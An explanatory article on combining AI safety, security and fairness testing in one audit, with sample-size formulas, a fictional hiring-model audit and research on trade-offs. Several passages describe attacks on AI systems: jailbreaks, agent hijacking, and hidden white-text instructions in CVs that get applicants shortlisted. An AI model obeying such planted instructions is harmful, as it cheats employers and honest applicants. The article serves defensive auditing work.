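# What happens when safety, security and fairness testing are merged into one AI audit

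## The three kinds of testing and what merging them means

Organisations that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) test it for several kinds of failure. Safety testing checks whether a system harms people or its surroundings, even when nobody attacks it. Security testing checks whether an adversary can make a system leak, fail or act against the interests of its owner or users. Fairness testing checks whether a system's errors or outcomes differ unjustifiably or unlawfully between groups of people.

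Safety, security and fairness testing can each form part of an audit, a systematic, evidence-based examination that ends in a stated conclusion about whether claims are true or standards are met. The organisation under examination, the auditee, usually pays the auditor. A merged audit is one engagement that covers safety, security and fairness. Writers who describe AI auditing in general terms often assume something close to this. *What is an AI audit?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer on IBM's website, describes a single examination in which auditors compare error rates across demographic groups, run reliability tests and try to expose vulnerabilities. But the people who do these three kinds of testing come from different professions, and they differ on what counts as a failure and how to prove one.

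### Safety testing

Safety engineers have long worked in fields such as aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor control, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes. They look for hazards, or conditions that can lead to harm, whatever their cause, and they study a machine together with its operators and surroundings.

The word "safety" has a different origin in AI research. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace it to worries in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence, and then to research on accidents in machine learning. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the AI meanings of "safety" seldom overlap with the engineering meaning, which centres on human lives, the environment and critical assets.

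A safety tester asks whether the system behaves as it should in the conditions where it will be used. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed, and so has a chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice. The evidence is usually a rate, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's own tests on three models. Before release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the largest of the new models rewrite the final reply, and counted the replies that broke its rules. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The estimate depends on the sample, which left out conversations with images and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

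### Security testing

Security testers take their aims from information security: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody can tamper with the system or its data) and availability (the system keeps running). Lin and colleagues break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A threat is a possible hostile act or event against one of the three aims. Testers examine the model and much of what surrounds it, including training data, hidden instructions and stored conversations.

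A security tester needs only one working attack to report a finding. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that this is because an attacker may be able to trigger at will a fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses. They describe safety and security as two different mathematical problems. Let L(x) be the loss that input x causes. Someone working on safety tries to reduce the average of L(x) over the inputs that ordinary use will produce, while someone working on security tries to reduce the maximum of L(x) over every input an attacker could construct. If one input in a million causes a loss of 1 and the rest cause none, the average is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1, so the system looks excellent to the safety tester and broken to the security tester.

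A search that finds no attack proves much less, because the next attacker may be cleverer. Security teams therefore rely on red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, by hand or with automated tools. OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and planned to keep searching after release.

### Fairness testing

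Fairness testing began in education and employment, and Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced its measures back through half a century of tests in those fields. Competing definitions of fairness appeared in the years after the US Civil Rights Act, with no agreement among them, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, dated the subject's spread into machine learning and software engineering to about 2008, and found that 89% of the publications on testing software for fairness had appeared since 2019.

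Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection that makes a system's behaviour depart from the fairness condition required of it. Somebody therefore has to choose the condition before anyone can find a failure. Take software that gives applicants good or bad credit scores:

- Statistical parity requires that men and women receive good scores in equal proportions. In symbols, P(good score | man) = P(good score | woman).
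- Equal opportunity requires equal proportions only among applicants who really are good risks.
- Equalised odds adds a second requirement, that bad risks in both groups have the same chance of wrongly receiving a good score.

Some fairness conditions conflict, and a system may be mathematically unable to satisfy them all, so the same software can pass one fairness test and fail another. Fairness testing also needs different evidence from ordinary software testing, where an engineer can typically judge one output by itself. A fairness tester has to compare outputs for different groups, which means knowing or inferring who belongs to which group and collecting enough cases from each to tell a real difference from chance.

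### One chatbot reply, three readings

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied whether OpenAI's models answer people differently according to their names. One prompt, from a public collection of real chats, asked for five projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The researchers sent it many times with different stored user names, and the mix of education and engineering answers shifted with the name.

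Suppose a user with a woman's name receives a list of classroom projects. A safety tester finds nothing harmful in it, and a security tester finds no attack or leak. A fairness tester who sees only this list finds nothing either. The fairness tester has to compare many replies to see that women get classroom projects more often and men get engineering projects more often. A small change in wording can remove this difference. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, both names got the same mix of answers.

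Because replies vary by chance, Eloundou and colleagues counted pairs of replies that fitted a harmful gender stereotype and subtracted pairs that reversed it. Across random English prompts, the resulting rate was below 0.1% for every model. This overall rate did not show how much the results varied by task. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, exceeded 2%.

Safety and security testers can disagree over a single reply as well. Say a user gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals, but the instructions are too naive to work. Qi and colleagues report that critics see no practical safety hazard in such cases. From a security point of view, the attacker still broke a mechanism the developer set out to protect. Qi and colleagues think the breach deserves study in its own right because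 more capable models will give more dangerous answers. Their case is stronger now that OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so a tester can no longer assume that the answers a model refuses to give would be useless.

### Why people use "safety" and "security" interchangeably

Lin and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper to settle the boundary between AI safety and AI security, which they draw at intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, data or conditions of use, and AI security as its property of withstanding intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice adds a checksum, a short number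 computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to check that it matches. But an eavesdropper could rewrite the message and compute a new checksum, so to also detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

They trace the confusion to the field's history. Early writers on AI safety used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from powerful machines, a goal broad enough to include almost any harm. Some of their successors kept using the word that broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for instance, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Cybersecurity researchers meanwhile developed their own vocabulary in a separate community.

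Language also makes safety and security harder to tell apart. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate Chinese term for security in computing. Qi and colleagues note that Russian also has a single word, and that nuclear weapons negotiators had to spell out the difference. Even in English, "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or AI's effect on national security, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes.

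The UK government used "security" in the national-security sense when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons development, cyberattacks and crime as the institute's concerns and excludes bias, but quotes the minister, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias.

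Intent is a workable dividing line for most engineering problems, but some cases are hard to place. Qi and colleagues mention users who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. Fairness is even harder to place. A hiring model may reject women because of old data or because a saboteur altered the data, and the rejected applicant loses the job either way. Lin and colleagues put bias under safety, while *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats "safety and security" as one category, resilience to misuse and attack, and puts fairness under legal compliance. Qi and colleagues assign fairness to a distinct community whose knowledge safety work may need. An auditor who offers "safety and security" may therefore have promised a fairness test or not, depending on whose definitions the contract uses.

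### Five things an audit can merge

Two engagements can both carry the label "combined" and have little in common. An organisation can merge any of the following without merging the rest:

- The contract: one agreement fixes the scope, price and deadline for all three kinds of testing.
- The team: the same people, or specialists under one lead, do all the work.
- The tests: a single test produces evidence about more than one property.
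- The report: all the results appear in one document.
- The verdict: the auditor gives one overall conclusion, such as a pass or a certificate.

OpenAI's system card reports separate tests in one document, with sections for disallowed content, jailbreaks and fairness towards users with different names. In the contents list, which runs to page 79, the bias section starts on the same page as the section after it. Page counts are a poor measure of how much testing OpenAI did, but a section this short gives readers little of that testing to inspect.

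Shared tests are rarer. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether various jailbreaks can force a model to produce each of 25 types of harmful content. From each attempt, a tester would learn something about both the attack and the harm, but nothing about unequal treatment. Chang and colleagues define safety to include behaving "fairly", yet their 25 types, which include hate speech and harassment, don't cover giving one group worse answers than another. They do list bias among supply-chain threats, as something an attacker might plant in a model.

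To reach a shared verdict, an auditor needs a rule for combining results. If the auditor averages scores of 95, 95 and 50, the system gets 80, which hides the weak result. If the auditor requires a pass in every area, the same system fails.

Holistic AI, an auditing company, described an audit service in a September 2023 entry in the UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques. The client picks one or more of five risk areas: bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability. The company's team first rates the system's overall risk, then assesses the chosen areas, recommends fixes and writes a report. If the results and the fixes are satisfactory, the team declares that the system conforms to a given standard, practice or regulation. It can also declare conformity conditionally, with fixes outstanding.

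The client thus gets one contract, one team, one report and potentially one verdict, although each area is assessed separately. No area is called "safety". The nearest are efficacy, the risk that a system underperforms at its job, and robustness, which covers failure after changes in the data as well as failure under attack. Robustness therefore combines average performance on changed data with worst-case performance under attack. Holistic AI does not explain in the entry how it weighs the two, or whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another.

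### Three possible results and their signs

Merging may leave a coverage gap, a kind of failure within the stated scope that nobody tested for. A report has such a gap if its title, scope or conclusion names an area for which it has no test result, or only the wrong sort of evidence, such as a single error rate where the reader needs a comparison between groups. Qi and colleagues describe a gap of this type in American medical regulation. Device makers already had to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched the technical report for Llama 2, Meta's language model, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security.

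Merging may also create conflicting incentives, where whoever controls the engagement gains by doing less in one area. Signs of this would include tests cut, findings downgraded or fixes postponed in one area, while the area that a customer, regulator or manager rewards kept its full share of the work. Holistic AI's terms make this possible, since the client chooses the areas and the company that recommends the fixes also declares conformity. The catalogue entry records no case of a client or auditor taking advantage of this.

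The hope is that people working together will find problems that separate tests miss. For example, Lin and colleagues suggest that an adversary could exploit a model's predictable bias to target disinformation. A fairness tester could document the bias, and a security tester could show how to exploit it. A sign of this benefit would be a specific finding that needed both kinds of evidence, ideally one that earlier separate tests had missed. Lower cost is also a benefit, but a merged audit can be cheaper simply because it tests less.

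### How much evidence exists

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) is a review of "system integration audits" of AI. It does not measure what happens when auditors merge safety, security and fairness testing, including how often these results occur. Integration here means the coordinated working of components within one AI system, of a system and its surroundings, or of several AI systems. An audit of how hospital doctors use a diagnostic tool's advice would therefore qualify even if it measured only accuracy.

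The review by Davis and colleagues offers indirect evidence of how many documents on AI auditing cover safety, security and fairness together. They selected 58 documents from 4,259, and 65.5% of the 58 propose or conceptualise an audit approach rather than apply an existing one. Safety is among the qualities to be assessed in 22.4% of the documents, security in 20.7%, fairness in 31.0% and lack of bias, which they counted separately, in 44.8%. They don't report how many documents cover all three kinds of testing, but it can be at most 12, because only 12 include security. At least one document, an audit catalogue, does cover all three, grouping them with three other qualities under the heading of trust.

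A document can name a quality without testing for it, and the 58 documents are not a random sample of AI audits, because the reviewers selected them for their attention to connected systems. Nearly two-thirds of the documents describe several roles sharing the audit work, and Davis and colleagues found that such documents tend not to specify who leads or who is accountable for the outcome. The database searches ended in November 2024, so the count excludes government pilots and company programmes from the two years since then.

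## A worked example: one hiring model and one test budget

Suppose an employer wants to buy a model that reads each applicant's CV, writes a short summary of the applicant and decides whether to shortlist them. The employer hires one firm for a merged audit, with one contract, one team and one report, and wants a single verdict. Someone has to check every summary against the CV, which limits the audit to 4,000 test runs, each using one CV. The case and its results are fictional, but the formulas are standard.

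The auditors have three questions:

- Fairness: does the model shortlist some groups of applicants less often than others?
- Safety: when nobody is attacking, how often does the model put a damaging falsehood in a summary, such as a criminal conviction that the CV never mentions?
- Security: can an applicant get onto the shortlist by hiding instructions in the CV, for instance in white text on a white page?

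### Fairness: enough people in every group

The auditors compare groups with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the model shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes this ratio for the city's bias audits of hiring tools.

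The women's ratio of 0.80 in this example is also exactly at a traditional warning line in American employment law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *EEOC Reminds Employers That Automated Decision-Making Systems Might Discriminate* (2023) describes the "four-fifths rule" as a quick test for whether a hiring procedure has a disparate impact, which means it disproportionately excludes a protected group even if its criteria look neutral. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that applies the rule, plans to withdraw the guidelines behind it. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

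Whatever its legal status, a ratio of 0.80 means little if it comes from ten men and ten women. The auditors have to decide how much error they will tolerate. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of announcing a gap when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the size they care about (the power). Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that, for two groups of equal size, comes to:

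cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. With rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 cases per group and 770 in all.

The choice of formula hardly affects the required sample size. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a different approximation, which gives 388 people per group. They also propose using the required sample size as a measure of bias, since a large bias takes fewer cases to detect. The size of the gap matters far more than the formula. To tell 50% from 45%, the auditors would need 1,562 people per group, about four times as many.

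The number of cases needed also depends on the definition of fairness. The auditors can use every CV to test for statistical parity, but to test for equal opportunity they can use only those of qualified applicants, whom they must first identify. In an example with US census data on incomes, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases for equal opportunity as for statistical parity.

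So far the auditors have compared only men and women. New York's rule also covers combinations of sex and ethnicity, and its sample table has 14 such groups. At 385 runs each, these groups would take 5,390 runs, more than the whole budget. If the auditors knew beforehand which group the model selects most, they could test 890 people from that group and 242 from each of the other 13, but this would still take 4,036 runs.

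Even 5,390 people are too few, because more comparisons produce more false alarms. If 13 independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair model would have a 49% chance of at least one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, lowered the significance threshold for its main findings from 0.05 to 0.0028 for this reason. One model rated five of six race and gender groups above a nameless control for the same strong finance résumé, but only one of those differences passed the stricter threshold. If the auditors of the hiring model split a 5% overall chance of a false alarm across 13 comparisons, they would need about 683 people per group, or more than 9,500 in all.

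Auditors need fewer CVs if they compare only one characteristic at a time, such as men with women. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) calculates that 768 cases spread evenly over eight groups would detect a gender effect of about 10 percentage points with a probability of 0.89, and a race effect of about 19 points almost certainly. Each case counts towards both comparisons. Similarly, 770 CVs spread evenly over 14 groups would include 385 men and 385 women, enough to compare the sexes. But with only 55 CVs in each group, the auditors could easily miss a model that disadvantages only Black women.

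*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that for very small groups, no gap is large enough to be conclusive. Suppose the model shortlists half of all applicants but rejects all four members of some group. A fair model would do this by chance one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% limit, so the auditors can only report that they don't know whether the model treats the group fairly.

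### Safety: what a clean record proves

The safety question concerns the share p of ordinary CVs for which the model invents a damaging fact. Suppose the auditors draw n CVs at random from real applications and find no inventions. The chance of a clean result on one CV is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, the auditors set this chance at 5%:

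(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the exact formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages. That formula requires 2,995 clean runs for the same claim.

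The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that real age-estimation software does not meet the second condition, because some people's ages are harder to judge. Random sampling solves this problem when estimating the average failure rate, because every draw has the same chance of picking a hard case. It does not help if the CVs are near-copies of each other. Three thousand CVs written from 300 templates may reveal little more than 300 would.

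Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. If the people checking summaries notice only half of the falsehoods, 3,000 runs with no reported falsehoods support a bound of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a group with 60 CVs in the sample, the bound is therefore 3/60, or 5%. The auditors may have shown that the model rarely slanders applicants in general but still know very little about how often it slanders members of that group.

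A budget of 3,000 runs also doesn't allow for even one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. If one falsehood turned up, the auditors would need about 4,744 runs in total, without a second falsehood, to support the same 0.1% claim.

### Security: why one success is enough

Now suppose a hidden instruction gets a CV shortlisted once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who submits 3,000 such CVs has a 95% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This is the rule of three applied to the attacker's attempts. If the successful wording keeps working, the attacker can reuse it or sell it to other applicants.

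Real attackers do better than this because they learn from their failures. The US standards agency NIST makes this point about agent hijacking, where someone plants instructions in material an AI system reads, much like the white text in the CV. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when testers developed new attacks for it. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts also raised the average success rate in the government's tests from 57% to 80%.

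The auditors of the hiring model should therefore use their security runs adaptively. They try known tricks and refine the ones that nearly work, but they have no formula for deciding when to stop.

The auditors also can't use attack runs to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed. That 10% success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and how good they were at improving them. If the auditors add these results to 3,000 runs on ordinary CVs that produced no failures, they get a failure rate of 2.5%, which describes neither ordinary applicants nor attackers. They can't correct this by weighting the results, because they don't know how often CVs containing attacks arrive, and most ordinary CVs had no chance of entering the attack sample.

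Success rates are hard to compare even between two attack tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, come from comparing unlike things. The counting rule alone can make a large difference. An attack that works on 5% of independent tries has a 5% success rate if each try is counted separately, but about 40% if ten tries are counted together as a success whenever any of them works.

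### Which runs can count twice

With separate samples, the auditors would spend 3,000 runs on safety and 770 on comparing men and women, leaving 230 for attacks. But the CVs in the safety sample are ordinary applications, and each run produces both a summary and a decision. The auditors can check the summary for falsehoods and use the decision to compare selection rates. If the sample has roughly equal numbers of men and women, they can use the same 3,000 runs for both tests and have 1,000 left for attacks.

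| Plan for 4,000 runs | Attack runs | Failure rate ruled out by a clean safety sample | Smallest gap the auditors would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples for safety and fairness | 230 | Above 0.1% | 10 points between men and women |
| One random sample for both | 1,000 | Above 0.1% | About 5 points between men and women |
| One sample balanced over 14 groups | 1,000 | Above about 0.22%, if the largest group is 16% of applicants | About 13 points between any two groups, before correcting for many comparisons |

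Compared with separate samples, the shared random sample gives the security testers more than four times as many runs and the fairness testers a more precise comparison, without weakening the safety result. Merging produces this saving only if the tests are shared, so a firm that put three separate test programmes in one report would not get it.

Sharing one test budget is harder when some groups are small. If 5% of applicants belong to one ethnic group, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) studied ABROCA, a measure of how differently a model separates good cases from bad ones in two groups. It found that when one group was much larger than the other, statistical power stayed low even with 2,000 cases.

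The auditors could instead test 1,500 people from the small group and 1,500 others. Their sample would then no longer resemble the real applicants. Suppose they find six falsehoods about the small group and none about anyone else. The raw failure rate is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. To estimate the rate among real applicants, they have to weight each group by its true share:

0.05 × (6 / 1,500) + 0.95 × (0 / 1,500) = 0.0002, or 0.02%

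Weighting corrects the estimate but doesn't restore the lost precision. Even if all 3,000 runs were clean, the auditors could rule out only rates above 0.19%, because just 1,500 runs would represent 95% of the applicants. A milder adjustment loses much less precision. With 385 people from the small group and 2,615 others, the fairness comparison has enough cases and the safety bound rises only to 0.11%.

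This budget is enough to test one small group, but not 14 groups. Singh and colleagues left open how to collect a single dataset that gives several different audits enough statistical power. For the hiring model, the practical answer is to agree on which groups to compare before testing, and to list the others in the report as untested.

All the runs must also test the same version of the model. If the developer repairs the hidden-text weakness halfway through, the earlier safety and fairness results describe a model that the employer will not use. Adjusting the model after seeing the results is also a problem. In their work on age estimation, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the software's cut-off after the test so that it made no errors on under-age people. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it would with a cut-off fixed in advance.

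### One score, three passes or a profile

Suppose the auditors convert their results into scores out of 100. The model gets 95 for safety, 95 for fairness and 20 for security. The security score is low because the testers found a sentence that gets almost any CV shortlisted when it is hidden in the text. The average is (95 + 95 + 20) / 3 = 70. If the pass mark is 70, the employer receives a certificate for the model despite the security flaw.

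This result depends on equal weights. If security has weight w and the other two areas share the rest, the total is 20w + 95(1 − w), which is below 70 when w is more than one third. The auditors also had to invent the scores, because an impact ratio, a bound on falsehoods and a working attack have no natural common scale. An impact ratio of 0.80 could score 80 points, because the women's rate is 80% of the men's, or almost none, because it is at the threshold for a legal warning.

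Averaging also gives the developer poor incentives. With perfect scores for safety and fairness, the model could get 10 for security and still pass. Skipping the security tests would raise its overall score to 95, the average of its actual safety and fairness scores.

If the model must instead reach 70 in every area, it fails. The developer then has to fix the security weakness and can't make up for it in other areas. The employer should treat an untested area as not passed, or the developer could again gain by leaving out a test.

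A rule like this also rejects some good models. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three. Each added test or demographic group lowers that chance, so a developer has reason to argue for fewer. An employer who sees only a single "fail" also can't tell which area went wrong, or how badly.

The auditors could publish the results side by side and let the reader decide. In *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing*, Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard that presents results this way. It has separate panels for principles such as fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency, and they describe no overall score. They tried it on credit models trained with 1,000 German loan records and on a collection of news articles about the war in Ukraine.

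The robustness results show why the separate figures matter. Teixeira and colleagues measured how well five models ranked good borrowers above bad ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. They then altered the loan records slightly to fool the models, measured again and divided the second result by the first. A decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, fell from 66.03 to 51.04 and had the best ratio, 77%. A random forest, which combines many such trees, fell from 90.56 to 60.28, a ratio of 67%.

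The decision tree was the most robust model by this ratio, but its 51.04 was the lowest of the five results on altered data and hardly better than guessing. It ranked first largely because its score on unaltered data was already low and had little room to fall. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the ratio and expect developers to discard poor models early. A reader who sees all three figures can discard the decision tree without relying on the developer to do so.

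The fairness panel reintroduces averaging on a smaller scale. Teixeira and colleagues define a "bias measure" as a weighted combination of five fairness measures. Their published values match the sum of only two of the five terms, 0.32 times the gap in selection rates and 0.12 times the equalised-odds gap, which compares error rates between groups. When they adjusted the decision tree to equalise error rates between applicants under 25 and older applicants, the selection gap fell from 12.38% to 0.38%, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 27.39% to 29.47%. The bias measure improved from 7.25% to 3.66%, even though the gap the adjustment was meant to close had grown.

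These percentages are also based on few people. Teixeira and colleagues report 5.71 older applicants for every younger one, so only about 149 of the 1,000 records concern people under 25, and any portion held out for testing contains fewer. A useful profile would show the group sizes and margins of error next to each gap. It would also separate measurements from self-assessment, because the dashboard's transparency charts come from a checklist that developers fill in themselves.

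For the fictional hiring model, a profile could read as follows:

- Safety: no damaging falsehoods in 3,000 random CVs, so the rate is probably below 0.1%, provided the checkers missed none.
- Fairness between men and women: the model shortlisted 50% of 1,500 men and 48% of 1,500 women, an impact ratio of 0.96. The true gap could be anything from 5.6 points in men's favour to 1.6 points in women's.
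- Fairness between the 14 combined groups: not tested, because the budget was too small.
- Security: failed. In 1,000 attempts, testers found a hidden sentence that gets almost any CV shortlisted.

The employer can see from the profile that the developer needs to strip hidden text from CVs before the model reads them, and that the repaired version will need new attack runs. But a hurried buyer could still read only the first two lines and sign the contract. An employer or regulator who wants to rule that out has to set a minimum for each part.

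## Experiments where fixing one property changed another

After the developer of the fictional hiring model repairs its hidden-text weakness, the auditors' safety and fairness results may no longer hold. This is more likely if repairs to one property tend to damage others. Such a tendency would be the strongest technical reason to test safety, security and fairness together.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviewed published evidence on five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness (a model keeps working when someone alters its inputs), explainability, and uncertainty quantification (a prediction comes with a usable estimate of its uncertainty). Improving one property could harm any of the other four, which gives 20 possible combinations, and Cresswell found at least one example of each.

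Auditors would class most of the privacy and robustness work as security, since both concern what an attacker can do. The review mentions safety only in passing, so it is mainly about conflicts between security and fairness. Cresswell also deliberately looked for harmful interactions and set aside helpful ones, so the 20 examples show that each kind of harm can occur, but not how often. Cresswell infers that such harm is pervasive, but researchers have more reason to publish a conflict than a fix that changed nothing else.

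### Adversarial training and gaps in accuracy

Cresswell defines accuracy disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups:

accuracy disparity = max over groups a and b of [accuracy on a − accuracy on b]

If a model is right for 92% of one group and 81% of another, and all other groups fall in between, the disparity is 11 percentage points. The measure doesn't depend on overall accuracy, so a model that is right 70% of the time for every group has a disparity of zero.

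Adversarial training, the main defence against altered inputs, can widen this gap. At each step, the developer takes a training example, searches for the small alteration that makes the model do worst, and trains the model on the altered version with the original's correct label. The model gradually learns to give the same answer for all inputs close to each example.

Some examples have less room for such a zone than others. Suppose an attacker can shift any picture by a distance of 2, on a scale where similar pictures lie close together. Trucks lie at least 10 away from everything else, so the model can protect them without losing accuracy. Some cats and dogs lie only 3 apart. The model can't answer "cat" everywhere within 2 of the cat and "dog" everywhere within 2 of the dog, because the two zones overlap. It ends up leaving one of them unprotected, and may then mislabel some unaltered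 pictures of cats. Accuracy falls on cats but not on trucks, so the gap between them widens.

Cresswell reports that earlier research found both lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and larger differences between classes. Researchers have blamed the way features are spread across groups, the difficulty of particular classes, and biases from earlier training. A class is a category the model predicts, such as "cat", so a gap between classes is not in itself unfair. It becomes a fairness problem when the hard cases come mostly from one group of people, such as applicants with foreign qualifications.

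### Fairness repairs and the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary is the border where its answer changes. If an example already lies close to the boundary, an attacker needs only a small alteration to push it across.

When a group is small, training fits the decision boundary mainly to everyone else, so the model may misclassify many of the group's members. A developer can correct this by giving errors on that group extra weight, which moves the boundary until the model classifies more of them correctly, though often by a small margin. Suppose a credit model accepts scores above 50, and reliable borrowers from a small group score 48. After the correction they score 52 and the model accepts them, but anyone who can lower a score by three points can turn a correct acceptance into a rejection.

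These borrowers are still better off than before, when the model rejected them even without an attack. But a security test of the old model could not have found the new weakness. Cresswell credits Tran and colleagues with showing that fairness repairs can shorten the average distance between training examples and the model's decision boundary.

### Gradient clipping and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M the training procedure and S any set of possible results. The guarantee is:

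P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, an attacker who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether a particular person was in the data.

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the model learns. For each example they compute a gradient g, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on that example. They clip any gradient longer than a limit C, average the results and add random noise:

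clip(g) = g × min(1, C / length of g)

Clipping shrinks gradients most on the examples where the model makes its largest errors, and these are often in small or unusual groups. Suppose the clipping limit C is 1. Ninety examples from a large group have gradients of length 0.5, and ten from a small group have gradients of length 4. If the gradients within each group all point in the same direction, they add up to lengths of 45 and 40. Clipping leaves the first total at 45 and cuts the second to 10, so the small group's share falls from 47% to 18%, and the model learns less about the people it was getting wrong.

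The noise makes this worse because it hides weak signals sooner. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about noise applied uniformly to everyone. Cresswell treats uneven clipping as the main cause of the harm.

Even two security goals can conflict. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. Cresswell reports that Song and colleagues tested six common defences against altered inputs and found that all six made membership inference attacks more successful. Fairness training can protect a model against standard membership inference attacks while making it more vulnerable to ones that take group membership into account, so an auditor who ran only the standard attack would record an improvement.

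### One compressed language model, several tests

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) measured privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness in language models before and after compression, which developers use to save memory and computing time. Low-rank factorisation, one compression method, replaces an n × m table of numbers inside the model with two thinner tables, n × r and r × m. If n and m are 5,000 and r is 1,000, this reduces 25 million numbers to 10 million. The method keeps the directions in which the table acts most strongly and discards the rest.

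The following results are for the 13-billion-parameter base Llama 2 model, before and after strong compression with the simplest of the three methods.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses recovered from training data, in whole or part | 3.99% | 0.02% | Better |
| Personal data revealed when asked directly | 5.67% | 56.58% | Worse |
| Personal data revealed after examples of refusing | 3.33% | 29.21% | Worse |
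| Personal data revealed after examples of revealing it | 33.53% | 29.47% | Better |
| Accuracy lost on altered film reviews | 18.78 points | 19.62 points | Slightly worse |
| Accuracy lost on altered question pairs | 37.51 points | 9.94 points | Better |
| Correct moral judgements without examples | 52.92% | 12.84% | Worse |
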